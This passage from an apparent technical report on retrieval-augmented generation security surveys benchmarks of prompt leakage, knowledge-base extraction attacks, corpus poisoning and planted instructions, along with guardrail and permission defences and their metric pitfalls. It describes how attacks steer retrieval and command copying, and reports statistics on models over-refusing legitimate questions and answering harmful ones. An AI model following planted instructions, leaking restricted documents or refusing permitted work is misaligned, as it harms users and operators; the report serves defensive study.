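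However, real prompts can contain such things despite the guidance. OWASP lists credentials, internal business rules, filtering criteria and user roles among the contents that a leak can expose. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000, which an attacker might try to bypass. Knowing the limit is of little help to the attacker unless only the chatbot enforces it, rather than the bank's own software.

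Some rules lose their value as soon as people know them, even when other software enforces them. Suppose the staff assistant's prompt includes the rule that the finance department doesn't check expense claims below 40 euros. An employee who reads this can file false claims for 39 euros without defeating any control. The remedy is still to remove the rule from the prompt, because the assistant can answer expense questions without it.

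Rules that the assistant needs are harder to deal with, because a model can't follow an instruction about which requests to decline unless the instruction is in its context. Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker who learns the exceptions to such rules can design a request that satisfies one of them. A leaked prompt can therefore make a later guardrail bypass easier. OWASP's guidance also says that attackers can use the contents of a leaked prompt in other attacks. It tells developers to put the important checks outside the model, where reading the prompt does not disable them.

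### Why extracting documents takes a two-part request

To copy documents from a knowledge base, an attacker has to influence both the retriever and the generator. If the attacker only asks the assistant to copy its context, the retriever has no topic to search for and tends to return the same few passages each time. Asking about a specific topic brings up relevant passages, but the generator normally answers in a few sentences of its own. Many extraction attacks therefore combine text that steers retrieval with a request to reproduce the retrieved passages.

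In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) call these parts "information" and "command". They compared six attacks under four defences on four collections: medical questions and answers, emails from the company Enron, Harry Potter text and a Pokémon encyclopedia. In this report, such an attack counts as direct extraction as long as the attacker is allowed to read the documents and no dedicated check is active.

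The six attacks differ mainly in how they steer retrieval. Three are baselines that use random sentences (R-TT), random word fragments called tokens (R-TK), or queries built to match randomly chosen embeddings (R-EB). DGEA is designed for coverage and aims each query at the part of the embedding space farthest from the passages it has already obtained. CopyBreak alternates between new areas and text adjoining what it has already extracted. IKEA uses natural-sounding questions and moves towards topics that have produced answers.

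Five of the attacks use the same command. IKEA doesn't use a command, so it is harder to detect, but it extracts much less verbatim text. On a Vietnamese medical collection that Qi and colleagues tested separately, the word overlap between the answers and the retrieved passages was about 99% for DGEA and 2% for IKEA.

### What the four measures count

**Retrieval effectiveness** measures how efficiently the questions explore the knowledge base:

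distinct target passages retrieved / all passages retrieved, counting repeats

Suppose an employee sends the staff assistant 200 questions and the retriever returns five passages for each, 1,000 in total. If these include 245 different passages and he wants any document he can get, his score is 24.5%. The score counts only retrieved passages, so it would be the same if the assistant had refused every question. It also depends on how many questions he asks. The first scores 100% because all five passages are new to him, and later repeats lower the score. The score doesn't measure how much of the knowledge base he has obtained. In the Enron collection, which has about 517,000 entries, even 1,000 different passages would be 0.2% of the total.

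**Generation effectiveness** is the average similarity between the answers and the passages retrieved for them. Qi and colleagues calculate it both from shared wording, using ROUGE-L, and from similarity in meaning. The measure doesn't account for repetition, so copying the same passage 200 times would earn a perfect score. The meaning-based version also gives credit to good, legitimate answers, because they resemble their sources.

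The benchmark calculates generation effectiveness for attacks with a command by pairing each passage with its copy in the answer and adding up the similarities. IKEA's answers blend several passages, so the benchmark compares the whole answer with all the passages joined together, which gives one similarity value per question. The printed formula still divides by the number of passages in both cases. If the calculation follows the formula, it understates IKEA's generation effectiveness relative to the other attacks.

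**Combined effectiveness** covers the whole route from question to answer:

distinct target passages retrieved and reproduced / all passages retrieved, counting repeats

A passage counts as reproduced when its similarity to the answer exceeds a chosen cut-off. Of the four measures, this one most closely reflects what an attacker obtains, but a low score doesn't show whether the retriever failed to return the material or the generator left it out. A passage just below the cut-off isn't counted, even if the answer included its most sensitive sentence.

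**Attack success rate** in this benchmark is the share of questions for which the retriever returned at least one target passage and a language-model judge rated the answer informative. It doesn't measure how much leaked. When the target is the entire knowledge base, a colleague's question about parental leave also counts as a successful attack if it gets a helpful answer. A high rate for IKEA may therefore mean only that the assistant answers ordinary questions.

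### A score that rises under a defence

The table gives retrieval effectiveness in percent, averaged over the four collections. The threshold is a defence that discards passages that are not similar enough to the question. In the last two columns, Qi and colleagues also made each attack avoid questions similar to its earlier ones.

| Attack | No defence | Threshold | No defence, varied questions | Threshold, varied questions |
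|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TK | 20.3 | 11.2 | 25.1 | 14.3 |
| R-EB | 56.9 | 28.7 | 71.8 | 36.8 |
| R-TT | 11.7 | 6.0 | 12.4 | 7.7 |
| DGEA | 60.9 | 24.0 | 67.2 | 30.4 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 31.3 | 35.5 | 36.5 |
| CopyBreak | 26.5 | 22.4 | 27.7 | 23.4 |

DGEA scores more than twice as high as IKEA without a defence, but IKEA leads when the similarity threshold is applied. DGEA's score falls because its queries aren't natural language and match no document closely. On the medical collection, their similarity scores cluster around 0.2, compared with 0.4 for IKEA and CopyBreak, so the threshold removes far more of what DGEA retrieves. IKEA's lead is narrow, and R-EB passes it under the threshold, 36.8 to 36.5, when the attacks vary their questions.

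IKEA's own score rises from 24.5 to 31.3 when the threshold defence is on. This may be because the benchmark divides the number of distinct passages by the total retrieved, and the threshold shrinks that total. The same questions can't produce more distinct passages than before, since a threshold can only remove passages. Suppose that in the staff assistant it cuts the retrieved passages from 1,000 to 639 and the distinct ones from 245 to 200. The score rises from 24.5% to 31.3%, although the employee has obtained 45 fewer distinct passages.

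IKEA chooses each question based on earlier answers, so the defence may also have pushed it towards more productive topics. The published averages can't separate the two effects. The same denominator also makes DGEA's loss look smaller. If the threshold cut the number of passages DGEA retrieved from 1,000 to 500, a fall in its score from 60.9 to 24.0, or about 60%, would mean a drop from 609 distinct passages to 120, or about 80%. A tester should publish the number of distinct passages obtained for a fixed number of questions alongside the ratio.

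### How the four defences compare

| Defence | How it works | Where it works best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query blocking | A language model reads each question before retrieval and rejects apparent extraction attempts | Attacks with an explicit request to copy text | IKEA, which makes no such request |
| Similarity threshold | The retriever discards passages that match the question poorly | R-EB and DGEA | IKEA and CopyBreak, whose questions resemble the documents |
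| System instruction | The system prompt tells the generator not to reveal raw or private text | Most attacks with an explicit request to copy text | IKEA |
| Summarising | An added instruction asks for the shortest summary that answers the question | Verbatim copying in all six attacks | Facts that survive paraphrasing |

Qi and colleagues rate the threshold as the strongest of the four. At 0.3, it clearly reduces the retrieval effectiveness of the random attacks and DGEA, but affects CopyBreak and IKEA less. At 0.5 or 0.7, it brings the effectiveness of nearly all attacks close to zero. But recall also drops sharply between 0.3 and 0.7, so the retriever finds fewer of the passages that honest users need. The settings that stop natural-sounding extraction therefore also make the assistant much less useful to staff. Operators have to find their own value because typical similarity scores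 vary between embedding models and collections.

The system instruction works better here than in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, where a simple instruction changed little. The two experiments use different targets and models. Their attackers also differ in persistence: the five attacks with a command keep the same wording throughout the comparison of defences, whereas Zheng and colleagues' attacker switched approach when one failed. The results therefore show only that the instruction stops these fixed commands, and a determined attacker would try others. The same caution applies to query blocking, which this report classes as a guardrail.

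Summarising sharply reduces word overlap. On the Vietnamese collection, it cut the overlap from 99% to 13% for DGEA and from 100% to 4% for the random-token attack. Some of this reduction is automatic, because a summary uses fewer of the original words. If the assistant condenses a page about one employee to a sentence that includes her salary, the overlap is small but the salary has still leaked. Summarising does protect the passages when a question is unrelated to them, because the generator finds nothing relevant to summarise and may return an empty answer.

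Rewriting the documents before indexing them made answers less similar in meaning to the passages than summarising or the system instruction did. When Qi and colleagues tested SAGE, an existing rewriting method, on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections, the average similarity fell to 53.1%. But they estimate that rewriting the Enron emails would take 22.6 billion tokens, about $6,100 and more than ten days, compared with $1.60 and two hours for the Pokémon collection. An operator would also have to rewrite each document whenever it changed.

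### What else changes the result

DGEA needs an embedding model to plan its queries. Qi and colleagues tested every pairing of three embedding models for the attacker and target on the Enron emails. DGEA worked well only with matching models and lost much of its effectiveness otherwise. IKEA and CopyBreak performed about equally well in every pairing because they use natural-language queries, whose meaning all three models capture in roughly the same way. DGEA's high scores therefore apply to an attacker who knows or correctly guesses the target's embedding model, which an ordinary employee often can't do.

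The storage format also affects how much an attacker can extract. The benchmark compared whole entries, fixed-length chunks that overlap by 20%, and triplets, which reduce a text to statements such as "employee – earns – amount". Triplets gave attackers the most private information per token retrieved. Chunks gave them the least, because cutting breaks up the content and the overlaps repeat it. Since triplets are short by design, this result does not show whether an attacker with a fixed number of questions would collect more facts in total from them.

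All four generators in the benchmark date from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They are old by October 2026, and two were small even at release. Their results don't show whether newer models leak more or less. The two GPT models followed commands to copy passages more faithfully than the open models did, which Qi and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following. Newer models follow instructions better still, which would raise leakage. But the bluntest command had the lowest success rate because it often triggered trained refusals, and more refusal training would lower leakage.

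Qi and colleagues compared the resources each attack needs to prepare 200 queries on the Harry Potter collection. IKEA and CopyBreak use the most language-model tokens because they call a model repeatedly to refine their questions. The random-sentence attack needs one call per query. DGEA and R-EB need none, but they use computing time to search for suitable tokens, and DGEA is the slower of the two. The random-token attack needs almost no resources. (The benchmark appears to swap the labels of the two least demanding attacks in this comparison, so the ordering here follows its definitions of them.) The comparison leaves out any fees or usage limits at the target, where 200 questions from one account may also attract attention.

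## How well do guardrails hold, and what does a bypass achieve?

Most of the extraction tests described so far ran against a generator with no dedicated guardrail, but operators usually add at least one. How well a guardrail works depends first on its position in the pipeline, which determines the text it can examine.

### What each check can examine

| Check | Where it acts | What it examines | What it has no access to |
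|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Before retrieval | The user's question | The retrieved documents and the answer |
| Trained refusal | Inside the generator | The whole prompt, including retrieved text | The asker's access rights, unless the prompt states them |
| Instruction in the system prompt | Inside the generator | The same text as a trained refusal | The same access rights |
| Output filter | Before release | The answer, often with the question | The source of each fact, and whether the asker may have it |

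The instruction isn't a guardrail as defined earlier, but it belongs in the comparison.

In the staff assistant, an input classifier could block a question that asks for everyone's salary. It wouldn't catch instructions hidden in a file from the shared folder, because it checks only the question, which may be innocent. Operators can't assume that their product checks retrieved text. The AWS documentation page *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data* states that guardrails in Amazon's Bedrock service cover the input and the generated response but not the retrieved passages. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists a separate check that filters passages before the generator receives them, though it describes input and output checks as the most common. A check on retrieved passages counts as part of the retrieval rules defined earlier.

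An output filter can detect a salary in an answer, but it can't determine from the text alone whether the salary is the user's own, so it also needs the user's identity. AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock* describes a design that adjusts the guardrails to each user and also limits which documents the retriever may fetch for that user's role.

Adding harmless text to a guardrail's input can make it less accurate. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as guardrails: three versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify unsafe content, and two open models from OpenAI. Each model classified 6,795 harmful questions twice, once alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict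 into a wrong one. The share of harmful questions that the guardrails missed rose by about 7.3 percentage points.

The passages mostly had the opposite effect on harmless questions. When She et al. tested 1,569 questions that sound dangerous but aren't, adding the passages changed about 14% of the verdicts, and two-thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. Encyclopaedic text apparently makes a "safe" verdict more likely, whatever the question. Output filters were also unstable, changing 8.4% of their verdicts when they received the passages along with the question and answer.

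A single passage was enough to cause most of the instability. More reasoning by the larger OpenAI model reduced verdict changes by only 0.5 percentage points at the input and 1.5 at the output, and the smaller model used up its token allowance before reaching a verdict in about a fifth of cases. An operator could instead check the question and the passages separately, so that the passages can't affect the verdict on the question. She et al. did not test how well the guardrails classify passages on their own.

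### Misses, false alarms and cost

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of attacks it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate questions or answers it blocks. A judge can make the same two kinds of error, but it only scores responses and doesn't block them. A model can do either job, but if a tester uses the same one for both output filtering and judging, the measured attack success rate will be close to zero, because the filter has already blocked nearly everything the judge would count as a success.

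Suppose employees send the staff assistant 10,000 questions a month, of which 10 are attacks. An input classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate questions. It stops nine attacks and misses one, but it also blocks 0.02 × 9,990, or about 200, legitimate questions. Only nine of the roughly 209 blocked questions, about 4%, are attacks.

In general, if b is the share of questions that are attacks, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

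genuine share of alarms = (1 − m) × b / [(1 − m) × b + f × (1 − b)].

The same classifier would look far better on a test set with 1,000 attacks among 10,000 questions. It would raise 900 genuine alarms and 180 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be genuine. That share is higher only because attacks are more common in the test set, so it is a poor guide to daily use.

At ten attacks a month, perfect detection would stop one more attack, while halving the false-alarm rate would spare 100 legitimate questions. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be genuine. Whether 200 wrongly blocked questions are too many depends on what happens after a block. An employee who only has to rephrase a question loses a minute, but automatically reporting her to her manager is serious when 96% of the reports would be wrong. Catching nine of the ten attacks is also weaker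 protection than it seems if attackers can try again.

Trained refusals also block legitimate questions, and in a RAG assistant a retrieved document can trigger the refusal of a question that the assistant would otherwise answer. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired legitimate questions with sets of three, five or seven passages, most of which deliberately included harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the legitimate questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. A clean knowledge base would produce much lower rates, since refusals of legitimate questions rose with the number of harmful passages.

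Maskey and colleagues reduced the rate at which Llama refused legitimate questions to 4.3% by adjusting its internal activations as it generated text. They state that the model still refuses when it should, but their main results cover only legitimate questions. A model that never refused anything would score perfectly on that measure, so an operator would also need to know how often the model answers requests it should refuse.

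The position of a guardrail also affects its cost. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a customer whose guardrail blocks the question pays only for that check. If the guardrail blocks the answer, the customer pays for both checks and for generating the answer. Output checks also add a noticeable delay, because an application that must check the whole answer first can't display it word by word as the generator produces it.

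### Trained refusals in the presence of documents

Developers mostly train and test refusals on questions without retrieved documents. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 5,592 harmful questions with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the models received the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia and instructions to answer only from them. The researchers used Llama Guard 2 to classify the answers. All the questions were asked directly, so any forbidden answer meant that the trained refusal had failed without any attempt to bypass it.

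An and colleagues found large increases in unsafe answers with retrieval in eight of the eleven models. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. With retrieval, its unsafe answers fell into all 16 risk categories, up from seven.

To test whether dangerous material in Wikipedia could explain the unsafe answers, the researchers used two models to label the retrieved paragraphs. They counted a set of paragraphs as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in each situation.

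| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
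| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Nine of the eleven models gave unsafe answers more often with safe documents than with no documents. Unsafe documents raised the rate much further, but they were so rare that 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers were given with safe documents. Removing unsafe documents from the knowledge base would therefore not have prevented most of the unsafe answers.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as drawing on an article about countering climate-change denial to write a speech denying climate change. Other times, it added dangerous details from its own training data, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that summarising sources differs too much from the situations in which the model learned to refuse.

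Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, but its low rate of unsafe answers partly reflects poor reading comprehension. It also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents. Zephyr-Beta had little safety training left to weaken.

The two right-hand columns don't isolate the effect of the documents, because the documents in each were retrieved for different questions. Most of the unsafe sets concerned malware, which was one of Llama-3-8B's weak areas even without retrieval. The judge may also have made different errors in the two settings. Llama-3-8B refused almost everything without documents, and refusals are easy to classify, but with documents it wrote more substantive text about dangerous subjects, which is harder to classify.

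Adding safety instructions restores only part of the drop in refusals that retrieval causes. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five models access to Wikipedia or web search and measured how often they refused two sets of harmful requests. On one set, Gemma3-4B refused 88% of requests without retrieval and 63% with Wikipedia. Instructions to consider safety before searching and check the answer afterwards raised that to 79%. On the other set, GPT-4o mini refused 76% with the instructions and 85% without them, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

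### Asking the same question with different documents

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put the same 346 harmful questions to each model in four conditions, so differences between questions couldn't explain differences between conditions. The model received either no documents, an article containing at least part of the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, or harmless articles on unrelated subjects. The researchers supplied the articles directly, so a poor retriever couldn't make a model look safe by failing to find them. They counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three automated judges flagged it.

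All five models gave harmful answers most often when an article contained the answer, and least often when the articles were unrelated. When the articles covered the topic but didn't contain the answer, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4-14B's rate was slightly above its very low rate without documents. Only Qwen-2.5-7B's rate was clearly higher.

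Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured how often an answer contained the specific harmful information requested. The percentages below are higher than the rates of harmful answers, partly because the judges did not count some correct answers as harmful when they described historical events or carried a disclaimer.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Articles on the topic | Unrelated articles |
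|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Phi-4 declined one question as dangerous when it had no documents, but when it was given articles about gardening, it replied that the documents didn't cover the subject. The second kind of refusal offers no protection once the right document is in the knowledge base, so the near-zero rates with unrelated articles don't mean that the refusals became stronger. Testers should count the two kinds separately.

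Both studies found that documents containing harmful information make harmful answers much more likely, and that refusal rates measured without retrieval don't hold for a RAG assistant. Both also found that safe documents don't guarantee safe answers, though the newer evidence for this comes mainly from one model. The ranking of models by safety only partly holds when documents are added. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1 were the safest both with and without documents, but Qwen fell from third safest without documents to least safe with articles on the topic.

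The studies differ on how common the safe-document effect is. An and colleagues found it in most of their models, including a close relative of the Llama model that showed no increase in the later study. Newer safety training may explain some of the difference. The later study also checked that its topic articles did not answer the particular question, whereas the earlier study's rule could label a set safe when only one of the two models had flagged it, so a few harmful paragraphs may have passed as safe.

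Neither study gives an exact rate that an operator can adopt. The three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* agreed only moderately. One flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud and another flagged 16.2%. The test was a single run on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It left out commercial models because the questions would have broken their terms of service. An operator has to test the chosen model with the assistant's own documents attached.

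### Bypass as an end and as a means

Both studies measured forbidden answers, such as instructions for violence or fraud. The attacker wants the answer itself, so a successful bypass achieves the attacker's goal. *RAG-Safety-Bench* excludes privacy, so its rates don't show how well a filter protects private data such as a salary table.

A bypass is a means to an end when the guardrail protects something else the attacker wants. For example, the staff assistant's output filter blocks individual salaries. A manager who may see only averages gains from bypassing the filter only if the generator has received the individual salary rows. If the retriever supplies only precomputed averages, any individual salary in an answer that gets past the filter is a guess. The query blocking in Qi and colleagues' extraction benchmark was also this kind of guardrail, since it protected the documents from extraction.

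A single success rate for forbidden answers and leaked data hides the effect of a fix. Suppose a tester tries for 50 forbidden answers and gets 20, then tries for 50 salary rows and gets 10, for a combined success rate of 30%. If the operator then replaces the rows with averages, the tester can no longer get any of them, but the combined rate falls only to 20%. This looks like a modest improvement, even though the fix completely stopped the salary leak and had no effect on the forbidden answers. Stopping those would take a better refusal or output filter.

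When a tester uses a bypass to get protected data, they should also record whether each response got past the guardrail and whether it contained that data. The first result measures the filter, while the second measures the whole system, including the permissions behind the filter. A canary placed in the protected data can show whether it leaked.

Some policy violations involve no attacker. For example, a manager asks in good faith for the average salary of a team with only one member, and the answer reveals that person's pay. The filter should have blocked the answer, but this was not a successful attack because the manager wasn't trying to obtain a forbidden response. The operator should still record and fix the fault, but counting it as a bypass would make the attack success rate depend on how many ordinary questions the test included.

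Yu and colleagues' results suggest that retrieval can make such faults more common. They also tested questions that people may ask without bad intent but that invite stereotyped answers. Gemma3-4B refused 96% of one set without retrieval and 52% with Wikipedia, although nobody had tampered with the articles. A tester can measure the ordinary rate of violations by running legitimate questions through the assistant before any attack. If one produces a forbidden answer, the tester should check the retrieved documents for planted text before ruling out an attacker.

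## What can an attacker do through the retrieval step?

A guardrail checks a question or an answer, while the retriever determines which documents the answer draws on. An attacker can use the retriever to reach restricted documents, or plant a document for it to return to other people. The operator can prevent the first attack by enforcing permissions, and limit the second by controlling and cross-checking what enters the knowledge base.

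### How restricted documents reach the wrong person

The ingestion program has to index every file, so it usually runs under an account that can read them all, and the developer has to copy each file's restrictions to its chunks. Even a correct copy can go out of date. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) examines the common design that stores vectors in one database and metadata in another. If the personnel department restricts a document on Monday and the two databases synchronise on Tuesday, the assistant may show it to everyone for a day. Keeping everything in one database removed this delay and ended leaks between customers in the paper's benchmark of 50,000 documents. Deletion can fail in a similar way. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* mentions a Microsoft 365 Copilot workflow that exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

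Developers can also forget the permission check. Schneider (2026) explains in *RAG security* that a vector database query retrieves text by its similarity to the question rather than by document name, and that many products rely on the application to add a permission filter. One feature that omits the filter is enough to cause a leak, even if the person asking means no harm.

Without a filter, leaks can be very common. *Securing the Agent* (2026) reports leaks on 52% of queries in a synthetic test where different customers' documents were nearly identical in meaning. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which tests AI agents' stored memory instead of a document collection, unfiltered retrieval put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 contexts. The rate depends on how closely the forbidden material resembles what people ask about. Only 50 of the staff assistant's 1,000 documents are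 restricted, so most questions wouldn't retrieve any of them, but questions about pay often would.

### Checking permissions before or after the search

An operator can restrict the search to permitted documents, or search everything and discard the forbidden results. Either method keeps forbidden text away from the generator, provided the permission check happens before the application assembles the prompt. But discarding results can leave too few. If the retriever returns five passages and four come from the salary table, an employee without access to that table gets an answer based on the one remaining passage.

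In *Securing the Agent*, filtering after the search stopped every leak, but the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top five results fell from 100% to 0.2% as the collection grew from 100 to 50,000 chunks. Filtering during the search avoids this loss.

Fetching extra candidates helps up to a point. Suppose the generator needs k passages and the retriever fetches αk. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) shows that filtering leaves fewer than k exactly when the hidden share of the candidates exceeds

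1 − 1/α.

With k = 5 and α = 4, the retriever fetches 20 candidates, and fewer than 5 permitted ones remain when more than 75% are forbidden. The average share of forbidden documents doesn't predict these shortages well, because they affect particular questions. Only 5% of the staff assistant's documents are restricted, but a question about pay grades could draw 16 of its 20 candidates from the salary table.

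The memory experiment fits this formula. When permissions were checked before ranking, no forbidden item entered any of the 200,000 contexts, and retrieval found about 30 percentage points more of the permitted evidence than it did without filtering. Filtering after ranking worked equally well, but each test had only eight distracting items, too few to fill the filter's window of 20.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies, appears to contradict these results. It cites an experiment by Namboothiri in which fetching passages before checking authorisation exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries. The experiment may have counted forbidden passages as exposed once the retriever fetched them, before the check. Exposure at that stage matters if a reranker or another agent can read the passages, or if a log stores them. A tester should therefore record whether forbidden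 text reached the candidate list, the prompt or the answer.

Enforcing permissions inside a database doesn't always prevent leaks either. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes an attack on PostgreSQL, a widely used database that can restrict access row by row. PostgreSQL sometimes evaluates a user's search condition before the permission rule, so response times can reveal whether a hidden row matches. An attacker who can write sufficiently flexible conditions can reconstruct the row. Users who can only type questions normally can't control these conditions, but an assistant that turns questions into database queries might let them.

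### Why telling the model to withhold is weaker

*SD-RAG* (2026) proposes removing protected content before the generator receives the text. It argues against giving the generator everything with instructions about who may see what, because prompt injection can override those instructions.

Models also make access-control mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) asked models to write database queries that respected each user's permitted rows. In a small study of 298 cases, DeepSeek-Coder broke the rules about 50% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 3%, but Claude was too strict in about 10% of cases, compared with 1% for DeepSeek-Coder. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) found a similar trade-off on the same kind of task, whether the researchers used prompts, a separate verification step or further training. Neither experiment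 involved document retrieval, so the rates may not carry over to a RAG assistant.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate outside the model. The gate compares the user's role and assignments with the document's label and refuses access unless every condition holds. It does not take the question as input, so rewording the question cannot change its decision. Its decisions matched its policy on all 2,520 combinations of 24 users and 105 synthetic clinical documents.

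That result shows only that the gate applies its labels correctly. When Thornton and colleagues had language models write the labels, the models identified a document's sensitivity correctly in 78–86% of cases, but one configuration reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23% of documents. Labelling the same documents five times with an identical request changed between 13 and 124 access decisions, depending on the configuration. On US health-privacy court cases, the most accurate configuration was right 87.8% of the time but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. The researchers conclude that accountable staff should write the policy.

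Simpler filters also depend on reliable labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* found that 25 of the 26 access-control studies it reviewed reported improvements, but that leaks returned when labels were wrong or a model had to infer permissions. One defence was still vulnerable when 5–10% of its labels were corrupt.

*Permit* (2026) adds that document filters can't prevent every indirect leak, because a model may combine or infer information from permitted text. For example, an employee who is allowed to see a team's average pay before and after one person joins can calculate the newcomer's salary. Each average is permitted on its own, so the operator has to decide whether to release those averages at all.

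### The two conditions for a successful planted document

*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) calls the two conditions retrievability and generation effectiveness. If R means that the retriever returns the document and C means that the answer changes as intended, then

P(success) = P(R) × P(C | R).

The second factor is the probability that the intended change occurs when the retriever has returned the document, so the two factors don't have to be independent.

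Suppose the company's hotel limit is 120 euros, and an employee plants a page that gives it as 200. A tester asks about the limit in 100 different wordings. The retriever returns the planted page for 40 of them, and 30 of the resulting answers give the false limit. The attack's success rate is the retrieval rate times the share of those answers that are false, or 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%. If a better reranker halves the retrieval rate, the success rate falls to 15%. If training instead makes the generator more likely to follow the official policy, and the share of false answers falls to 0.25, the success rate is 10%.

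Combining the two repairs would give 5% if neither affected the other, but they may interact. A page that passes a stricter reranker may answer the question especially directly, which could also make it more persuasive. The tester therefore has to measure the second factor again after changing the first.

Measuring both factors also shows which component needs work. If an attack succeeds 3% of the time, the retriever may almost never return the attacker's document, or it may always return the document and the generator may nearly always ignore it. In the first case, the operator is relying on the ranking to keep the document out, and an attacker might overcome that with a better-written document.

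*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures the retrieval stage separately and varies how much the attacker knows about the question. It also counts the legitimate evidence that planted text pushes out of the results. Losing that evidence can make an answer worse even if the generator never uses the attacker's claim.

### How chunking and reranking change the first factor

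PoisonedRAG is the best-known poisoning attack. According to Schneider, five documents written for one question changed the answer over 90% of the time, even in a collection of millions. This result doesn't show how well such documents work in a pipeline that splits them up and reranks the pieces.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four attacks with and without these steps. The table gives success rates in percent for GPT-4o on Natural Questions, a collection of real search questions with answers in Wikipedia.

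| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2 | 13.3 |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2 | 15.1 |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3 | 32.2 |
| CRCP, designed for chunking and reranking | 92.8 | 92.2 |

Splitting a document into chunks can separate the text that matches the question from the text that contains the false answer. With chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. Nie and colleagues found that a chunk needed about 70% to survive reranking reliably.

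CRCP kept about 81% and was nearly as successful in the full pipeline as without it. Its main version assumes the attacker has models of the same type as the target's, but not the target's own models or exact chunk size. Ordinary chunking and reranking therefore stop most attacks that ignore them, but an attacker who prepares for them can still succeed.

The success rates also need care because an answer can count as both correct and successfully attacked. For PoisonedRAG without chunking, 32.6% of answers contained the correct answer and 88.2% counted as attack successes. These add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of the answers must have met both criteria, perhaps by mentioning both versions. A colleague may check the policy after reading "120 or 200 euros" but probably won't after reading only "200".

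### False claims and planted instructions

A scanner that looks for hidden commands can't detect a planted page that only gives a false hotel limit, and the generator works as intended when it reports what the page says. To defend against false claims, the operator has to control who may publish on a subject, give official sources priority, or compare each claim with other documents.

An attacker might plant an instruction for the generator to send the conversation to an outside address. Comparing the instruction with the official expense policy wouldn't help, because it contains no claim that the policy could contradict. Defenders can instead detect commands in retrieved text, train the generator not to obey them, or limit what its tools can do. Schneider recommends scanning documents before indexing and then scanning the assembled prompt, because some instructions become apparent only in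 combination with other text. Removing an instruction doesn't remove any false claims in the same document.

### What RAG Security Bench found

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAG Security Bench to compare 13 attacks under the same conditions. Seven are targeted attacks, meant to produce a particular wrong answer. Three are denial-of-service attacks, which make the assistant refuse to answer a chosen question. The other three are trigger-based attacks, meant to make it refuse any question containing a certain word or phrase.

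The benchmark uses five question-answering datasets and two expanded versions of each, which add documents that contain the correct answers. For each class of attack, Zhang and colleagues chose 100 questions that the assistant did not answer the way the attacker wanted before the attack. The standard set-up gives GPT-4o mini the five best-matching passages, and the same model judges the answers.

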